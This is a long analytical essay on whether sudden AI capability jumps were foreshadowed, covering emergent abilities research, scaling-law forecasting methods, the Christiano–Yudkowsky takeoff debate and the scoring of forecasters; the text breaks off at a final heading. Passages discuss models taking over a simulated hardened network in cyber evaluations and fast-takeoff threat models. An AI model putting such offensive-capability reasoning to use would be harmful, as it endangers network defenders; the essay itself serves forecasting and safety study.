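In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had won the ImageNet contest four years earlier, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Programs became good at many narrow tasks, such as spotting a bleed in a brain scan, and regulators approved hundreds of them. But radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, compare it with the patient's history and discuss it with other doctors. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to *The New York Times*. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He still believed he had been right about the direction, but not about the timing.

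IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. That same week, IBM announced a medical partnership and expected the first products within two years. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on a Watson project for choosing cancer treatments, then shelved it without using it on patients. In 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations from a related product, and in 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business. The quiz was a poor guide to how Watson would perform in medicine. Every clue had one agreed answer, Watson didn't have to answer when its confidence was low, and it lost only a little prize money when it answered "Toronto" to a clue about American cities.

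### The slow cases and the fast ones

Self-driving cars seem slow compared with image recognition and Go partly because people judged them by a different standard. AlexNet and AlphaGo only had to do well on a test or in a match, while self-driving cars were judged by when people could ride in one. Image recognition would also count as slow if the standard had been replacing radiologists. Driving improved quickly on a test too, from 7 miles of desert to 132 in nineteen months.

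ChatGPT is the harder comparison, because people also judged it by using it, yet it spread within weeks. Its mistakes usually did little harm, and users could ignore a bad answer or ask again. Mathematicians can likewise discard a hundred failed proofs and keep the one that a computer has checked, and hackers can often try again after a failed attack. But a self-driving car can't retry a junction it gets wrong, and a doctor who has to check every AI recommendation saves little time. Software also costs little to copy, whereas each robotaxi service needs cars, depots and often permits.

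The most useful question about a new demonstration therefore seems to be how serious its mistakes would be. But this explanation was fitted after the event, and it rests on three slow cases, two of them in medicine, that are all famous because they disappointed people. Banks also adopted cheque readers early, even though errors were costly, because the machines could pass half the cheques to a clerk.

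## Whether small models give warning of what large ones will do

A small language model may differ from a large one in little except size, which makes it the most direct prototype in any of these cases. The self-driving cars of the 1990s, by contrast, drove on different roads from a robotaxi service and had a person ready to take over. Small models usually show a coming ability in weak form if someone measures it finely enough. But this gives warning only about larger models that developers train and use in much the same way.

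### The claim of emergent abilities

Developers measure a training run by its *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. As compute grows, a model's average error in predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve, which researchers have traced over a range of more than ten-million-fold. Scores on particular tasks often don't improve so smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models scored near chance and larger ones suddenly succeeded. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and said that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating the small models' scores.

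On the MMLU exam questions, models with up to about 10 billion weights did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. In another test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 failed this test when given one example, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed with about eight times the compute and without the redesign they had suggested, so GPT-3's failure had been a poor guide to what a larger model could do.

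### Ten digits at once

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of digits right | Whole answers right |
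|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

When answers are ten digits long, raising the average number of correct digits from five to seven barely changes the share of answers that are entirely correct, but raising it from seven to nine and a half increases that share from 3% to 60%. A short test can hide the early progress completely, because a model that gets six digits in ten right has a better-than-even chance of failing all of 100 questions.

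The argument held up when Schaeffer and his coauthors tested four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, even though digits are not really independent. Scores for whole answers jumped with model size when the answers had four or five digits. When the researchers instead counted the corrections each answer needed, the same outputs showed smooth improvement with model size. With many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on whole answers.

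They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the claimed cases. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that counts only the model's top choice. And with so many combinations of task, measure and model family, a few would probably look like jumps by luck. (Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at about a million, but their own figures multiply to about 90,000.)

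Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the probability small models gave to the right answers rose steadily with model size, even while their scores stayed near chance. But they could not use this to predict the size at which the scores would rise.

### Jumps that remain

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the reply by Schaeffer and colleagues had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues had claimed only that some of the reported cases were mirages.

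One problem is that people often care about the whole task. A bank can't use a sum with nine correct digits out of ten, and a proof with one false step may prove nothing. Taking over AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps. If the steps were independent, a model that succeeded at 90% of them would finish about 3% of its attempts, and one that succeeded at 98% would finish about 52%. The network's defenders would face a sudden change even if the skill at each step had improved gradually. Forecasters can use the 2023 argument to work out where to look for a warning, but they still have to choose the finer measure in advance and know how the parts combine, which is easy for addition and much harder for a research problem in mathematics.

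Some jumps also remain when performance is measured more finely. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, a 2024 paper, reports that on MMLU and a similar benchmark, C-Eval, the probability that models gave to the correct answer stayed flat until their next-word error fell below a certain level, and then rose. The Brier score, which measures the error in a model's stated probabilities, also stayed flat until that point and then improved. Schaeffer and colleagues had used the same score to make another model family's jumps disappear, so the result depends on the task.

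For some tasks, a small model cannot give any warning. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. It is unknown how many practical skills work like this.

Whether a small model shows an ability also depends partly on luck. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports experiments on models of five sizes, with ten random starting points for each size. Some abilities appeared abruptly, at unpredictable moments in training. Zhao and colleagues had earlier found that, on many tasks, models of the same size either succeed reliably or fail entirely, and that larger models are more likely to succeed. One small model's failure is therefore weak evidence that larger models will fail too. If one in ten models of that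 size would succeed, testing only one would miss the warning nine times out of ten.

### Forecasting from weaker models

Predicting a large model's score on a task is fairly easy once small models score clearly above chance. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's coding results from models trained with a thousandth of its compute. Prediction is hard when every existing model still scores near chance.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, dealt with this by giving weak models extra training on the task. They took versions of a 3-billion-weight model saved at different points in its training, almost all of which scored near chance. The more examples of the task they trained these versions on, the earlier in the original training the ability appeared. They fitted a curve to that shift and extended it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary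 prompt, to predict the point at which a model with no extra training should start to succeed. They checked this prediction against models with 7 and 13 billion weights.

The predictions came close on all four tasks, but only up to 4.3 times the compute ahead on MMLU, 3.9 times on school word problems, and about two times on the other two tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put growth in the compute of the largest training runs at about five times a year. At that rate, the method would give between five and eleven months' notice.

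In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight ordinary benchmarks, without training any models of their own. They found that three underlying factors explained about 97% of the variation. Using the weaker models, they then fitted S-shaped curves linking these factors to performance on harder tasks, and tested the curves on the stronger models. On four tasks from the 2022 list of emergent abilities, the typical error was 6 to 11 percentage points, compared with 11 to 35 for curves based on compute alone. Many of the jumps had looked abrupt partly because the original charts showed so few models.

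The team published its formulas in May 2024, and they also worked well on 20 models collected by that September, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. This was a real test, but not quite a forecast of an unseen model, because the formulas need the new model's own scores on ordinary benchmarks. For example, they can predict how well GPT-4 will do as an agent from its scores on exams and short programs. To predict how a model will do before it is built, a forecaster must first extrapolate those ordinary scores from compute.

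The longest reach so far comes from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They gave small models hints, such as part of a worked solution. On school word problems, models trained with less than 10²² operations scored almost nothing unaided. With a random half of the words of the solution in view, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations got more than 7% right. A bigger hint had much the same effect as a bigger model, so a single formula could describe both:

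accuracy ≈ *S*(*a* × log compute + *b* × size of hint + *c*)

Here *S* is an S-shaped curve, and the full version adds a floor and a ceiling. The researchers estimated *a*, *b* and *c* from small models with hints, then set the hint to zero and put in the compute of a large model to predict its score. In their best version, a stronger model that had seen the solution supplied the hint by influencing the choice of each word. A model trained with 10²³ operations scored 25.9%. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, the researchers predicted that score to within 3 points, while the standard method's prediction was 13 points too low. Across several model families and benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

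Predicting across a thousandfold increase in compute would give a little over four years' warning at recent growth rates, but I would not count on that much. The large model already existed, and its training used about a thousandth of the compute of today's largest runs. Only one of the five model families was built for this kind of comparison. Accuracy also depended on training several models at most sizes. With one model per size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The hints require a worked solution to every problem, so the method could not have predicted when a model would prove an open conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis.

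Less careful forecasts are much worse. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. The paper's own experiments suggest that small models mislead partly because they are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. The researchers could not reliably estimate even the smooth trend in next-word error when they tried 16 combinations of settings at each model size, but trying 256 gave them an accurate estimate. Few people search that thoroughly, so a small model that shows no sign of progress may simply be badly tuned.

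### When the recipe changes

All these methods assume that the large model will be a bigger version of the small ones. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how long such forecasts stay accurate. They used thousands of open models to estimate the best score that developers could reach with a given amount of compute, then checked the estimates against later models. The estimates held well on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematics the best score for a given amount of compute kept rising.

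They estimate that for models with 13 billion weights, the best attainable score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% for the earliest models in the data to 94% for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge more heavily, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of this may come from longer training, because the comparison fixes the number of weights but not the compute. Still, a forecaster who had seen the early models fail at hard mathematics would probably have expected success to require a much larger model, when a later one of the same size was enough. The 2021 extrapolation of MATH scores went wrong in the same way.

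Small models can also be misleading about new prompting and training methods. In the models that Wei and colleagues reviewed, asking for step-by-step work beat asking for a direct answer only at around 100 billion weights. Training models to follow instructions hurt the performance of those with 8 billion weights or fewer. A developer who had tried either method only on a small model would have had good reason to drop it, yet step-by-step work became part of the reasoning models of 2024. Other researchers soon got smaller models of a different design to follow instructions, so the size needed for that ability was not fixed either.

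Ruan and colleagues later used weak models to predict the gains from step-by-step prompting quite well. By then the technique was two years old, so they could test it directly. Small models can help estimate what a known technique will do at a larger scale, but not what a technique will do if nobody has tried it on them.

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that researchers still disagreed about how unpredictable such leaps are, and that nobody could yet tell whether new prediction methods would make them easier to forecast. The results with hints came nine months later and give good reason for more optimism about larger models built the same way. They give less reason for optimism about the report's example, in which models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

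## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In each of the six AI cases, someone had publicly shown a weak version of the capability more than two years before the jump, and usually much earlier. In five cases, the first strong published number came only 3 to 22 months before the jump. In the sixth, self-driving cars, it came 25 years before the public could hail a driverless car.

| Case | First working demonstration | First strong published number | First niche deployment | Jump | Kind of surprise |
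|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Network reads handwritten characters, 1989 (23 years) | Record on ImageNet pictures, July 2012 (3 months) | Banks read cheques, June 1996 (16 years) | October 2012 | Performance |
| Go | First Go program, 1968 (48 years) | Network predicts 55% of expert moves, December 2014 (15 months) | Zen plays strong amateurs online, February 2012 (4 years) | March 2016 | Performance |
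| ChatGPT | GPT-2, February 2019 (3 years 9 months) | Raters prefer a small InstructGPT to GPT-3, January 2022 (10 months) | AI Dungeon, 2019 (about 3 years) | November 2022 | Adoption |
| Hacking | DARPA's contest for machines, August 2016 (9 years 8 months) | Systems find over three-quarters of planted flaws, August 2025 (8 months) | XBOW reports flaws to companies, June 2025 (10 months) | April 2026 | Performance and attention |
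| Research mathematics | FunSearch, December 2023 (2 years 10 months) | A quarter of FrontierMath, December 2024 (22 months) | ChatGPT user gets a solution to an open problem, January 2026 (9 months) | October 2026 | Performance |
| Self-driving cars | Dickmanns's van, 1987 (33 years) | Computer steers 98% of a drive across America, 1995 (25 years) | Rides for selected Phoenix residents, 2017 (3 years) | None. Public driverless service opens in October 2020 | Slow adoption |

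(Lead times are in brackets. For self-driving cars they run to October 2020.)

Deciding which number was the first "strong" one takes hindsight. If Minerva's 50% on the MATH benchmark counts, the lead time for mathematics grows from 22 months to more than four years. If the jump in mathematics came in May 2026, with the unit distance conjecture, every lead time in that row shrinks by five months. These lead times are good enough for little more than a rough comparison.

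### Which comparisons with older technologies are fair

Image recognition, Go and self-driving cars took 23, 48 and 33 years from the first working demonstration. These periods are similar to the median of 32 years that Gross and colleagues found between a technology's invention and its wide use, but the similarity means little for image recognition and Go, because their periods end with winning a contest and a match rather than with wide use.

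Older jumps in performance are a fairer comparison. Alcock and Brown crossed the Atlantic 16 years after the first powered flight, and the R-7 flew 13 years after the V-2 reached space. Physicists had only about a year between the first superconducting ceramic of 1986 and the temperature record that followed. The first strong results in AI also gave about a year's notice, and in both cases mostly to specialists.

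Sales data for consumer goods are a suitable comparison for ChatGPT because the surprise was in how people adopted it. ChatGPT took off far sooner after the first niche products than most consumer goods did, probably in large part because software needs no factories. OpenAI gained a million users in five days because those users already owned computers and phones, whereas a maker of early video recorders would have had to build and ship a million machines.

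Robotaxis do need machines, so it is fair to compare them with older technologies, and their adoption has not been especially unusual. Thirty-nine years after Dickmanns's van reached motorway speed, Waymo accounts for about one in every 10,000 miles driven in the United States. That is slower adoption than for the median technology, but ordinary cars took 69 years to reach a fifth of their peak use.

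The lead time from niche deployment fell with each of the five jumps, from 16 years to 9 months. Five hand-picked cases can't establish a trend, but one is plausible. The banks' cheque reader could do only one job, so someone had to build another system to recognise photographs. A general language model can gain a new skill before anyone builds a product for it, which leaves less time for a niche to form.

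### Whether, when and how large

Informed outsiders could usually have predicted that a capability was coming. They had good reason to expect by 2015 that a program would eventually beat the best Go players, and by early 2026 that AI would solve more open problems in mathematics. Even the optimists about self-driving cars were right about the direction of progress. But a forecast without a date is easy to get right and doesn't help much with planning.

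Dates were harder to predict, and people missed them in both directions. Bostrom and Coulom expected AI to beat a Go champion about eight years later than it did, while Nissan, Ford and Lyft expected driverless cars years too soon. Measured trends helped, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" even the faster of AISI's two estimates for hacking. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump.

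The size of a jump was the hardest part to foresee. The July 2012 result suggested an ImageNet error of about 24%, and AlexNet got 16.4%. The highest guess in OpenAI's betting pool on ChatGPT's first-week users was a tenth of the number it gained in five days. The public figures from August 2026 were consistent with anything from a few dozen new mathematical results to thousands. People mostly guessed too low for the five jumps and too high for self-driving cars, so raising every estimate would not have fixed the problem.

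### Why people missed the signs

Some of the best early results were on tasks that few people cared about. By early 2012, Cireşan's team had shown that its networks could sort Chinese characters into 3,755 categories, but vision researchers were focused on photographs. Most switched to the method within a year after it won on their own benchmark.

Sudden increases in effort also made old trends misleading. Individuals and small groups had set the trend in Go before DeepMind assigned a large team and far more hardware to it. Anthropic's credits paid for a far larger search for software flaws, and OpenAI gave one model thousands of mathematics problems. An outsider could measure past progress per year, but to predict these jumps they also needed to know the progress per dollar and how much would be spent.

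Companies also knew things that the public did not. DeepMind kept its win over Fan Hui secret for three months, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT. More openness would shorten this kind of delay, but it could not have brought OpenAI's August 2026 warning about Astra much earlier. In that warning, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said that its evidence came from tests over the past few days and that it had reached its conclusion the night before.

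Many people judged AI by the products they could try. The InstructGPT paper was public ten months before ChatGPT, but most people had never used a model like the one it described. In July 2025, the best public model scored 13 points on a set of Olympiad problems, while unreleased models from two companies scored 35. Benchmarks can also hide differences between models once scores approach the maximum. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 looked equal to Mythos Preview in some early comparisons because both models answered almost every question correctly. Newer, harder tests then showed a large gap in the models' ability to write exploits.

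### Christiano's argument

These lead times bear on an argument between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky about how AI will become powerful enough to transform the world. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that making a slightly worse version of something is easier than making the thing itself, so somebody will make the worse version first. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still change the world a great deal, and people would notice. He turned this into a prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. (It now takes about 25 years.)

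Christiano's argument depends on incentives. If a company could raise a huge sum to build an overwhelmingly powerful AI, another company could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to build a less powerful but still very profitable one. Competition also uses up the easy improvements. He therefore expects big jumps mostly in neglected fields, and smaller ones where many well-funded groups have been working hard for years.

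Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery as people but less than a tenth of our technology. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science, so a small change could release a lot of unused potential. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, so they should find such changes early. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the chimpanzees to a company with brilliant products that forgot to set up a sales department. Its sales would leap once it set one up, but few companies make that mistake.

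### Yudkowsky's reply

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the 2018 essay in writing. Yudkowsky agreed that there would be precursors, but objected that people can always find some after the event, and that having 95% of a technology doesn't give even 10% of its effect. For example, the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first successful aeroplane were not slightly slower aeroplanes.

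His best illustration is a nuclear reactor. Each neutron in it causes, on average, some number of new neutrons, and the total grows only if that number is above one. If a reactor starts with a million neutrons and the number is 0.999, about 45 are left after 10,000 rounds. If it is 1.001, there are about 22 billion. An engineer who had seen only the first reactor would have seen a precursor that was almost identical to the second but did practically nothing.

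A steady trend can also produce a sudden effect without any such threshold. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose ability triples every year but which people can measure only vaguely. When its ability goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper, but when it goes from 66 to 200 in a later year, it transforms society. Once researchers find the right scale, they see that progress was steady throughout.

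Christiano's main answer was that Yudkowsky should say in advance what he expected. If a view allows for almost any outcome, a surprising outcome should not count in its favor.

### Ten years ahead at Go

Go was the most concrete test of these ideas. In a later discussion, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky argued over how far ahead of trend DeepMind had been. Christiano put the earlier rate of progress at about 200 Elo points a year. A successor to AlphaGo that DeepMind described in 2017 was about 3,200 points stronger than the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of 5, which put DeepMind 11 years ahead of trend. Christiano lowered this to about ten years to account for faster hardware and for ratings inflated by self-play.

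Yudkowsky suspected that someone had picked the measure afterwards to make the history look smooth. Christiano replied that the graph he was using dated from 2014. He conceded that a jump of ten years was much bigger than the five he had first suggested, but still attributed the jump to how little anyone had spent on Go before.

This was a fair answer for Go, and AlphaGo's team and hardware support it. But it doesn't explain how to tell a neglected field from a crowded one beforehand. By 2026 several rich companies were competing to build the best language models, yet GPT-5.6 Sol had no success on AISI's hardest network and GPT-6 Astra had complete success about two months later. Christiano could say that few people had worked on that particular task, but someone can say that about almost any task after a jump, so he needs to say in advance which fields his theory counts as crowded.

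### How the two views fare

The cases support Christiano's claim that a weaker version comes first, and they suggest that it often comes from a competitor. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines a capability index that Anthropic calculates for its own models. The score had risen in a straight line, then gained about 8 points in the two months from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, a gain that had previously taken about six months. That put Mythos Preview about four months ahead of the earlier trend. But according to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, Ramez Naam compared it with every company's models and found no acceleration; Claude had only moved from well behind OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them. Ryan Greenblatt disputed that the comparison was meaningful. If Naam is right, people who followed only Anthropic saw a jump that they would not have seen by following the whole field.

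Yudkowsky's complaint about hindsight also has support. When OpenAI announced its Olympiad gold, Alexander Wei described progress as a series of tests, each with problems that take the best human contestants about ten times as long as those on the test before. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces the series, which runs from about 0.1 minutes per problem on the first test that models mastered to 1 minute on MATH, 10 on the AIME and 100 at the Olympiad. Models first got at least half marks on these tests in October 2021, June 2022, September 2024 and July 2025, so the tenfold steps took about 8, 27 and 10 months. Someone who had the scale in mid-2022 and assumed each later step would take as long as the first would have expected Olympiad gold in October 2023, 21 months too early.

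Yudkowsky overstates his case if he means that precursors give no usable warning. The 2014 papers gave Go players good reason to shorten their estimates, and OpenAI's statement about Astra gave three months' notice of a model that could take over a hardened network. Several months is enough time to install security updates, though probably not to pass a law.

Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to agree on one clear bet, recorded in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in early 2022. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave 16%. An AI did win gold, and a commenter reports that Christiano confirmed the loss. Since Yudkowsky had thought it twice as likely, the result should double his credibility relative to Christiano's on this question, if we trust both numbers. Christiano had said that losing would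 raise his estimate of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He had also said that the bet would provide little evidence about crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving.

The medal was also partly luck. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far harder. With a slightly different set of problems, the same models might have missed gold and Christiano might have won.

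Christiano was also too cautious about Codex, OpenAI's first coding model. In 2021 he guessed that its value would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. GitHub Copilot, which ran on Codex, had about 400,000 subscribers a month after it began charging, so any price above about $2 a month would have brought in more than $10 million a year. Yudkowsky made no competing forecast and said he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two.

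Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree most deeply about AI that improves itself, which none of the six cases tests. Christiano suggests asking how long a given AI would take to reach superhuman ability without human help, and guesses that this time halves every year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so the world would have about 13 years' notice, or somewhat less once AI speeds up the research. Yudkowsky expects a threshold, as in the reactor case. An AI below it would never reach superhuman ability alone, while one just above it might need very little time.

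Christiano has apparently moved towards the sudden view since then. He used to put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* who had spoken to him a few days earlier reports that he now puts the chance of a slow takeoff, as he defines it, at only 40%.

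## How forecasters should be scored when a jump was foreshadowed

Christiano and Yudkowsky made their bet on Olympiad gold in 2022. That year, 169 people in a forecasting tournament answered much the same question. The superforecasters among them put the chance of gold by 2025 at 2.3%, well below both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's estimates.

The usual scoring rules depend only on the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, not on what the forecaster could have known. Someone who gave AI a 2% chance of winning Olympiad gold in a forecast made in 2015 would get the same score as someone who did so in October 2022, four months after Minerva had solved half of the MATH problems. The second forecaster made the worse mistake and should get a worse score.

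### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 80 superforecasters and 89 experts had incentives both to predict accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions:

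| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. They may have been more accurate on AI as much because of general optimism about technology as because of their knowledge of the subject.

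The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individuals did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual, but there was no good evidence that it beat the trend rule. These results are little evidence of how well the rules would predict a jump, because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

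People can also learn quickly from a miss. Superforecasters badly underestimated the June 2022 MATH score in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, had commissioned on the platform Hypermind. A participant commenting on *AI forecasting one year in* explained that some of the overconfidence came from the software, which limited how wide a forecast could be. But the same participant thought the MATH result would very probably have been above their 95th percentile even without that limit.

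A year later, the forecasts by Steinhardt and the Metaculus community were well calibrated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the Hypermind superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. However, Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the superforecasters were far too low on MMLU but did better than the others on MATH.

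### Always six years away

Surveys of AI researchers show why one good result may not mean much. Alexander audited two surveys by Katja Grace, who asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones. The forecasts from the 352 who answered in 2016 looked excellent because, of the milestones Alexander could grade by 2023, six had come earlier than the median forecast and six later.

Grace asked 740 researchers the same questions in the summer of 2022. This time, nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, a program had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected those to take four to ten years.

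Alexander suspects that many people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the date. Over the six years between the surveys, the median milestone's predicted date moved back by three years. If people always say that a task is six years away, they will look brilliant if they say it six years beforehand and foolish if they say it three months beforehand.

Forecasts also depended on how the question was worded. In 2016 the median forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061. When Grace asked instead about automating every occupation, the median was 2138.

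Mathematics was an exception to the slipping dates. Between the surveys, the predicted date for proving theorems worthy of a top journal moved from 2066 to 2037. The researchers may have been reacting to Minerva, which Google had just announced. AI was proving theorems of that standard in 2026, so even the new date was about 11 years too late.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people, mostly at an early stage of their careers, about what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results:

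| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
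| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks because two errors partly cancelled out. People who answered before OpenAI announced o3 had a median about 30% below the eventual result, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high.

The participants did worse on revenue than on most of the benchmarks, even though they expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else. About 58% of their 80% ranges for revenue contained the true figure, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

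*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project, a monthly survey of 339 people, including highly cited scientists, economists and staff of leading AI companies. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard programming problems in the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

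In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest software tasks, measured in human working time, that AI could complete 80% of the time. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. Before the survey closed, Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. They answered in August and September 2025, and their median was 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. AI produced a solution to Navier–Stokes within about a year of the survey, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

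The experts' forecasts for AI by 2027 and 2030 were very close to the chance, based on the historical rate, that anyone would solve another problem. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prize began, a rate of 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution was about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040.

The formal answer could still be "No". Murphy and colleagues explain that a "Yes" requires a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prize. If people found the solution with AI's help, most of a panel of five specialists must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. If the institute publishes no report in time, a forecast that was badly wrong about the mathematics will score very well.

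### The Brier and log scores

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The *log score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. For both, zero is perfect and lower is better. For Olympiad gold, which AI did win in 2025:

- Superforecasters: Brier = (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95, log = −ln 0.023 = 3.77
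- Domain experts: Brier = (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84, log = −ln 0.086 = 2.45

By the same calculations, Christiano's 8% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.85 and a log score of 2.53, and Yudkowsky's 16% forecast gets 0.71 and 1.83. A 50% forecast would have gotten 0.25 and 0.69.

Under both the Brier score and the log score, forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe. If you think an event has an 8% chance and say so, your expected Brier score is 0.08 × 0.92² + 0.92 × 0.08² = 0.074. Rounding down to zero raises it to 0.08, and lower is better. The log score penalizes the rounding far more, because a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty if the event happens.

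The rules differ most for events that were thought unlikely, and most people thought these jumps were unlikely beforehand. A forecaster who had given Olympiad gold a 0.1% chance would have a Brier score of 0.998, hardly worse than the superforecasters' 0.95, but a log score of 6.91, much worse than their 3.77. The gap between two log scores also shows how many times as likely one forecaster thought the event was as the other did. The experts beat the superforecasters by 1.32, the natural logarithm of 3.7, because they thought gold was 3.7 times as likely.

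An average Brier score can almost completely hide a missed jump. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports an average score of 0.081 for superforecasters on a large set of questions. If a forecaster averaged 0.081 on 37 questions and then scored 0.95 on the Olympiad question, their average would rise to only 0.104. The log score is probably better for judging forecasts of jumps, as long as forecasters know beforehand how heavily it penalizes overconfidence.

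### What a simple rule would have said

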